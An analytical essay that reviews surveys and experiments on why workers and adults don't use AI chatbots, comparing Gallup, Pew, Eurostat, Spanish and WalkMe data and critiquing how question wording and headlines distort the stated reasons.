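Telling people that AI would save them time doesn't seem to be enough to make them use it. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers and told some of them how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their jobs. Those workers became more optimistic about the savings but no more likely to use ChatGPT. Even among workers who thought it could halve the time for a task, 50% to 60% did not intend to use it, according to Humlum's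 business school, Chicago Booth.

The workers most often cited their employer's restrictions or a need for training. The experiment didn't lift any restrictions or train anyone, so it can't show that either would have worked. It does suggest that voluntary training may not reach some of the people it is meant for. Women more often said they needed training, but men were more likely to sign up for information on how to use ChatGPT in their jobs.

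Most people who are given a tool try it. Gradient Flow's *New Data Reveals Why Most Gen-AI Pilots Fail*, a newsletter article that appears to describe the trial of Microsoft's Copilot by Dillon and colleagues at 66 large firms, reports that more than 90% tried it. How much they went on to use it seems to have depended heavily on the employer. Employees used Copilot in 75% of weeks at firms with high adoption, but in only 6% of weeks at firms with low adoption. The firms had recruited the participants, who may have been more willing to use it than the average non-user, and the comparison between high- and low-adoption firms was not randomized.

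Use can also grow with practice. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a field experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba. Agents who received an AI assistant used it in about 22% of their chats. Their average daily use rose during the trial, although some agents used it far more than others.

Few studies show how long such effects last. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave some of 453 professionals ChatGPT for a writing task. Two weeks later, those who had used it were twice as likely as the others to use it in their jobs, and after two months they were 1.6 times as likely. ChatGPT was new then, and a first try would probably change fewer minds now that most office workers have at least seen a chatbot.

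Trying AI on important work may do more to increase its use. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* describes an experiment at an online education company where an algorithm helped salespeople match each lead, or potential student, with a teacher. They had mostly used it for unpromising leads, so it seemed to perform badly, which confirmed their distrust. The company then briefly required some of them to use it for every kind of lead. Afterwards, their voluntary use was almost 16% higher than the comparison group's, and the difference did not fade. If the comparison group used the algorithm for 50 of every 100 leads, for example, the others would have used it for about 58.

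The title of Imperial's article claims much more than this result supports. The tool was a matching algorithm, not a chatbot, and the salespeople could see whether a lead turned into a sale. A lawyer forced to use AI for a month may learn only that she has to check every citation. The experiment also provides no evidence about people with an ethical objection, who would have a much better reason to resent being forced.

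### Does training itself work?

The evidence on training is weaker, and much of it comes from companies that sell AI. The consultancy Public First says Google's training pilots in Britain helped many of the people least likely to adopt AI, who were older, less confident and more often women. *How Hands-On Training Unlocks the True Value of AI in Schools* (Bagge, 2025) describes a study that surveyed 475 British school staff before and after training, which consisted of a two-and-a-half-hour session in person, followed by optional online sessions over three months.

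Surveying workers before and after training can't separate the effect of the training from changes that would have happened anyway. AI use among US employees rose from 45% to 53% between August 2025 and August 2026, and most of the new users had probably not taken an AI course. A fair test needs to compare trained workers with a similar group that gets no training.

In *Moving Laggards*, Alfaro (2026) registered such a test at one of Europe's largest banks, with about 10,000 employees. A quarter receive short training sessions, a quarter emails that suggest uses and reward trying them, a quarter both, and a quarter neither. The researchers plan to check whether any increase persists in weeks five to eight. They will also look separately at "laggards", employees who have access to AI but have not made it part of their work, so the trial is unusually relevant to Gallup's non-users.

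The trial has two drawbacks. Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, whose tools the bank uses, and the main outcome is the number of messages employees send, whether or not those messages are useful.

### Matching the help to the reason

Employers often offer everyone the same course, but non-users need different measures depending on their reasons for not using AI. The shares are from Gallup, and most non-users gave more than one reason.

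| Reason for not using AI | Share of non-users | What an employer could try |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer their present way of working | 46% | Put AI into software they already use, and let them keep some of the time it saves |
| Data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | Provide an approved tool and say exactly what staff may enter |
| Ethical opposition | 43% | Change the supplier, limit what AI is used for, or allow exemptions |
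| Doubt that AI can help | 39% | Try it on a real task from the job, and count the time spent checking |
| Tried it and did not find it helpful | about 25% | Try a newer tool or a different task |
| Do not feel prepared | about 20% | Offer training, with paid time to practise |

Providing an approved tool may considerably reduce workers' worries about data security. At Nesta, a British innovation charity, over 40% of staff surveyed named data security as a key barrier to using AI. Six months later, after Nesta had given everyone a licensed version of Gemini, only 10% were worried about data security when using approved tools. The two questions differed and Nesta had no comparison group, so the real improvement may have been smaller.

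Fear of colleagues' judgement needs a different remedy. The registered trial *Making Workers AI Ready* tests whether people use AI more after reading a statement meant to ease their worries about being monitored or judged for it. If the statement works, it would be far cheaper than a course. But a similar assurance didn't stop the freelancers in Almog's experiment from cutting back on AI, so the statement may have little effect.

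Gallup advises employers to set expectations for each role, including where people should not use AI. This is sensible, because a nurse who is told only that "everyone should use AI" won't know whether to use it for patients' notes, and a bus driver won't know what to use it for at all.

### When non-use needs no remedy

Employers don't need to turn every non-user into a user. A bus driver has little use for a chatbot, and an editor who objects to AI can do excellent work without it.

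Non-users don't seem to have lost pay so far, at least in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched. Using a chatbot had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used one every day or said it made them much more productive.

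Not using AI could still hurt workers' earnings later. Users were more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. But they were too few to affect the average, and people who change occupation may be unusually ambitious. AI has also improved a great deal since 2024, so a result from that year is a less reliable guide for workers now.

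Employers also have a fair complaint, since they pay for tools that some staff never open. In Imperial's article, Jiankun Sun calls paying for functions nobody uses a "nightmare scenario" for a business. Training is one way to avoid that waste, and cancelling licences is another. A transit agency that has bought a chatbot licence for every driver would probably do better to cancel most of them.

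## How far can the stated reasons be believed?

Non-users' answers are a fair guide to what they dislike about AI, but a poor guide to which reason matters most. When non-users across the European Union could give only one reason, 7% cited privacy and security. In Spain, where they could evidently give several, 44% did. Having no use for AI ranks at or near the top of every list that includes it. Ethical opposition is harder to judge because the surveys most like Gallup's did not offer it as an answer.

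### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

A list can prompt people to choose a reason they wouldn't have thought of themselves. An office manager who has never thought much about the ethics of AI might see ethical opposition on Gallup's list, remember a news story about data centres and tick that option. In an American experiment published in 1981, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what was most important for children to learn to prepare for life. About 62% chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but fewer than 5% said anything like it when they had to answer in their own words.

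The people who chose it weren't lying. Seeing it on the list probably reminded many of them of something they did believe. Likewise, Gallup's 43% could be accurate as the share of non-users who have an ethical objection to AI but too high as the share who avoid AI because of it.

Even adding a "don't know" option can change a poll's results. Kemp reports that when Gallup added one to its question about employers, the share who answered no fell from 56% to 40%, and the share who answered yes also fell.

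People can also tick several reasons without saying which one keeps them from using AI. A nurse who likes writing her own notes might tick both privacy and her preference for working as she does now. She does worry about patients' data, but she still wouldn't use an AI tool if the hospital bought a perfectly secure one.

In 2025, statistical offices across the EU asked people who had not used generative AI in the previous three months why not. The five answers were no need, not knowing the tools existed, not knowing how to use them, concerns about privacy, security or safety, and "other". Attwenger (2024) explains in *Measuring How People Use AI* that the questionnaire asks only for the main reason, to limit the burden on respondents. But the results that Spain's statistics office, INE, published for the same five answers add up to 207%, so respondents there must have been able to give more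 than one.

| Reason for not using generative AI | EU, main reason | Spain, several reasons |
|---|---|---|
| No need | 64% | 67% |
| Privacy, security or safety | 7% | 44% |
| Did not know how to use the tools | 14% | 43% |
| Did not know they existed | 9% | 25% |

The EU figures come from Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). "No need" is cited almost equally often in both columns, but privacy is cited six times as often in Spain. Spaniards may worry more about privacy than other Europeans, but hardly six times as much. Most people who cite privacy probably have another reason that matters more to them.

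Some reasons are also more flattering than others. People may be more willing to cite a principled objection than to admit they don't know how to use a chatbot. About two in ten of Gallup's non-users said they did not feel prepared to use AI effectively, and the true share may be higher. Gallup's survey is online, which should help people answer candidly. In a 2008 study, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau found that university graduates admitted bad grades more readily on a web form than to a telephone interviewer.

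Finally, people form opinions that suit what they already do. An accountant who never got round to trying AI may decide, when Gallup asks, that it couldn't help with her work. In a Swedish experiment from 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. They then secretly handed each person the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

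People who use AI tend to have a better opinion of it. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* reports that 68% of employees who had used AI with customers said it had a positive effect on those interactions. Only 13% of those who had not used it with customers thought it would. Experience may have changed the users' minds, or AI may suit their customers better. Some non-users may also be defending the way they already work.

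People usually have only a weak preference between two strangers' faces, and those with strong views are probably harder to fool. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who saw AI as a moral issue used it less when tested months later. That makes ethical opposition more believable as a cause than if people had only picked it from a list.

### Pew's survey of people who never use chatbots

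Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, overlapping with Gallup's survey by three days. Of these adults, 51% never used AI chatbots. Pew's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) reports how this group rated five possible reasons.

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 83% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% | 79% |
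| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 11% | 14% |

Pew's non-users, unlike Gallup's, include retired people and others without a job. Older people are overrepresented among them, because 77% of adults aged 65 or over never use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. Pew also asked about any use, at home or at work, so it would count a paralegal who plans her holidays with ChatGPT but refuses to use it for contracts as a user. Gallup would count her as a non-user.

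Pew's list of reasons also differed from Gallup's, with no ethical reason and none about whether AI could help with the person's work. Anyone who avoids chatbots on principle had to choose another answer, most likely that they weren't interested. The 60% who gave that answer may therefore include many ethical objectors, but Pew's results can't show how many.

Asking about each reason separately also makes it easy to agree with most of them. The "either" column adds up to 307% and the major reasons to 191%, so the average non-user accepted about three of the five reasons and considered nearly two of them major. A journalist could truthfully report that most non-users don't know how to use chatbots (55%) or that fewer than a third see this as a major reason (29%).

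The two surveys still rank the reasons similarly. In both, the most common answer is that people don't want to change what they do, privacy is a close second, and lack of skill is much less common. But "not interested" explains even less than a preference for one's current way of working. A person may lack interest because they have no use for a chatbot, distrust it or think using one is wrong.

Fear of judgement comes last by a long way, but Pew's survey is a poor test of it because it includes uses a boss wouldn't see, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe. People do seem to care about being judged at work. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why are half of Canadian desk workers reluctant to disclose AI use* describes a survey by Slack, which sells workplace messaging software. Half of Canadian desk workers were uncomfortable telling others that they use AI for common tasks, for fear of seeming lazy,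 less competent or dishonest.

Pew also asked non-users how likely they were to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. Only 5% thought it very or extremely likely and 16% somewhat likely, while 12% were not sure. Another 67% thought it unlikely, including 40% who said it was not at all likely. That 40%, about a fifth of all adults, may be a better measure of firm refusal than any of the stated reasons, although it also includes people who just have no use for a chatbot.

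### Why Gallup's own leading answer changed

The most common reason in Gallup's results was different in 2025. When non-users had to name their main reason, 44% said they did not believe AI could assist with their work, and only 11% cited resistance to changing how they work. In February 2026, 46% preferred to keep working as they do now, and 39% doubted that AI could help.

The 2026 survey let workers give several reasons and left out those whose employers had no AI. It also made the answer about habit easier to choose, because "I prefer to keep working the way I do now" sounds more reasonable than "resistance to change," which implies a fault.

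The increase from 11% to 46% in the share who preferred their own methods is not evidence that workers became more attached to their habits, because people could choose more answers in 2026. A carpenter who likes his own methods might have chosen "AI can't help" in 2025 because it was the stronger of his two reasons, but in 2026 he could have given both. The share who doubted AI's usefulness fell despite this change, probably because the 2026 question left out most workers in jobs where AI has little to offer.

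In 2025, Gallup also asked about the greatest barrier to AI adoption in respondents' workplaces. An unclear use case or value proposition came first at 16%, followed by legal or privacy risks at 15% and lack of training or knowledge at 11%, according to Kemp. Allwork.Space's *Gallup study shows AI ROI remains elusive for 95% of companies* (2025) presented these results under the heading "The Real Barriers", but only one percentage point separates the top two barriers.

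This question is about the workplace, not the person answering. A programmer who uses AI every day could say that her colleagues lack training, and an employee could name a legal risk that worries the company's lawyers but not him. People are also more likely to call an unclear use case a barrier for their employer than to give it as a reason for their own behaviour. The 16% can't be compared directly with the 39% or the 44%, because it measures a different doubt.

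### Did 80% of workers refuse AI?

In April 2026, *Fortune* reported in a headline that 80% of white-collar workers "outright refuse adoption mandates". That is far more than the about 8% to 10% of US employees who have AI at work and don't use it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, got the figure by adding two results from a survey of 3,750 people in 14 countries. In the previous 30 days, 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools at least once and done the work manually, and another 33% had not used AI at all. The sum is 87%, which Lichtenberg describes as roughly eight in ten.

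WalkMe, which ran the survey, is owned by the software company SAP and sells software that guides employees through other programs, so it benefits if employers believe their staff aren't using the tools they have. The respondents were 1,700 senior leaders and 2,050 office and hybrid workers, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees (WalkMe, *The State of Digital Adoption 2026*, 2026). Both percentages describe only the workers.

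The 54% includes workers who did only one task by hand in a month, which isn't refusal. A sales assistant who uses AI every day but writes one delicate email herself would be counted.

WalkMe's other results rule out the 80% refusal figure. More than half of the workers used AI at least weekly, and one in four used it daily. If the 54% and the 33% are separate groups, only 13% of workers are in neither, so at least 37% must have used AI every week and still been counted as refusing it. If the groups overlap, adding the percentages counts some people twice.

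The 54% may not be about AI. WalkMe's press release, *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), says these workers bypassed "AI tools", but the full report says they abandoned "enterprise tools", which could include a payroll system. The report also says a third of them did this repeatedly, or about 18% of all workers. That group would be a better starting point for finding people who regularly avoid the tools, though even they may use AI for other tasks.

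The 33% is closer to what Gallup means by non-use, but its meaning is also uncertain. *Workers bypass AI as trust gap widens, WalkMe warns* (Knowles, 2026) interprets it as no use in the past 30 days, while Lichtenberg later describes a third of the workforce as never having used AI. WalkMe's press release describes workers' behaviour as "outright rejection", yet the report says of the same third: "They're not resisting. They haven't been reached." Lichtenberg's article repeats this point near the end, but its headline contradicts it. The survey also doesn't report how many workers had been told to use AI, so it can't show how many refused a mandate.

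A week later the claim had become stronger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Most of you are rejecting AI*, wrote of "the 80% still holding out".

The explanations for this supposed refusal differ as much as the numbers. Lichtenberg writes that workers have stopped using AI because they fear what will happen when it works too well. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, told *Fortune* that workers take pride in what they do. The workers themselves mostly complained about the tools. WalkMe found that 37% skipped AI because it interrupted their work and meant moving data by hand. Of the workers who had given up on an approved tool, 30% said it didn't take account of what they were doing, and 29% said they had too little guidance to use it well.

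The workers' own answers are better evidence than either man's guess, but they describe the problems that WalkMe's product is meant to solve. WalkMe sells on-screen guidance, so it was likely to ask about guidance. The published results include no ethical objections, and they don't show whether workers had none or WalkMe didn't ask.

### What workers in other countries say

Spain's survey is the closest foreign match to Gallup's, because INE publishes separate results for people with jobs. About 12 million employed Spaniards had not used generative AI in the previous three months. Of these, 68% said they had no need for it, 42% were concerned about privacy, security or protection, 40% did not know how to use it, 27% had other reasons and 21% did not know it existed.

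The Spanish survey is still only loosely comparable to Gallup's poll. It covered any use of AI, including private use, and everyone with a job, whether or not their employer provided AI. Its non-users may therefore include people who have never heard of these tools and so aren't refusing them.

Manual and non-manual workers were about equally likely to say they had no need for AI (67% and 69%), even though chatbots suit desk work far better. One explanation is that the desk workers with the most use for AI had already started using it, so they no longer counted as non-users in the survey. Another is that people say they have no need for something when they haven't thought much about it. The share who said they didn't know how to use AI varied more with the job. It was 44% among manual workers and 38% among non-manual workers, and 48% among temporary employees and 38% among permanent ones.

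The EU survey is much bigger, with around 330,000 respondents according to Our World in Data, interviewed in person, by telephone or online. Eurostat's published summary of reasons covers everyone aged 16 to 74, not just workers. According to *AI monthly*, a newsletter from the bank ING, "no need" was the top reason in every eurozone country, and Spain had the highest shares of people who didn't know about generative AI or how to use it. If ING's figures for Spain are the ones INE published, those shares may be the highest only because Spaniards could give several answers.

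Some people may also hide their use of AI. In 2025, 48% of Danes said they had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 20% of Italians and 18% of Romanians. Euronews' *Who uses AI in Europe and where it's still taboo* (2026) questions the lowest figures and suggests that using AI is still taboo in some countries. If some people do hide their use, any reasons they give for not using AI would have to be invented. But the countries' populations also differ in age, education and digital skills, so the low figures may be accurate.

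Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, by contrast, covered workers in jobs where ChatGPT could save time. These workers most often named employers' restrictions and a need for training as obstacles. People in jobs that clearly suit AI can't so easily say they have no need for it, so they name other obstacles.

Gallup and Microsoft announced a survey module in April 2026 that may allow better international comparisons. Jones reports that it will cover more than 140 countries and ask how often people use AI at work and how much they trust it. It will help explain non-use only if it also asks people why they don't use AI.

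### Which reasons recur and which depend on the wording

The table puts the five sets of answers side by side. The wording differs from survey to survey, so only large differences mean much.

| Reason | US non-users, 2025, main reason | EU non-users, 2025, main reason | Employed Spaniards, 2025, several reasons | US non-users with AI at work, 2026, several reasons | US adults, 2026, major reasons |
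|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No need, no use or no interest | 44% | 64% | 68% | 39% | 60% |
| Privacy, security or safety | 8% | 7% | 42% | 43% | 54% |
| Lack of knowledge or preparation | 10% | 14% | 40% | about 20% | 29% |
| Prefer present way of working | 11% | – | – | 46% | – |
| Ethical opposition | – | – | – | 43% | – |
| Distrust of accuracy | – | – | – | – | 45% |

Having no use for AI is the most dependable reason. It ranks first in four of the five columns, and it remains common when people can give only one answer. It does not rank first in Gallup's 2026 poll, where every respondent's employer had adopted AI and the answer options included preferring to keep working the way they do now.

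The effect of the question format is clearest for privacy. Only 7% or 8% of non-users, on both sides of the Atlantic, give it as their main reason, but more than 40% cite it when they can give several. The 8% chose "feeling unsafe", which is a slightly different worry, but the pattern is still clear. Employers who fix their privacy problems will probably please many non-users but persuade only a few to start using AI.

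Lack of knowledge is among the reasons given in every survey, but it is never the most common. The share of respondents who cite it varies a great deal, partly because "not feeling prepared to use AI effectively" covers more people than not knowing how to use it. Someone can know how to type a question into a chatbot and still feel unprepared to use it for a client's tax return.

The share of respondents who say they prefer their present way of working depends heavily on the question's wording. It was 11% in one Gallup survey and 46% in the next. This reason also overlaps with having no need for AI, since a worker who is happy with how she does her job will often think she doesn't need it. Which of the two reasons she gives may depend on which one the survey lists.

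This comparison can't test ethical opposition, because only one of the five lists included it. The EU list suggests an upper limit on how common it is, much as Gallup's 2025 list did. Only about 6% of EU non-users fall under "other" reasons, so few of them can be avoiding AI mainly on ethical grounds, unless many objectors chose another answer, such as "no need". The share of ethical objectors could well be higher among people who have AI at work, since they have had to decide whether to use it.
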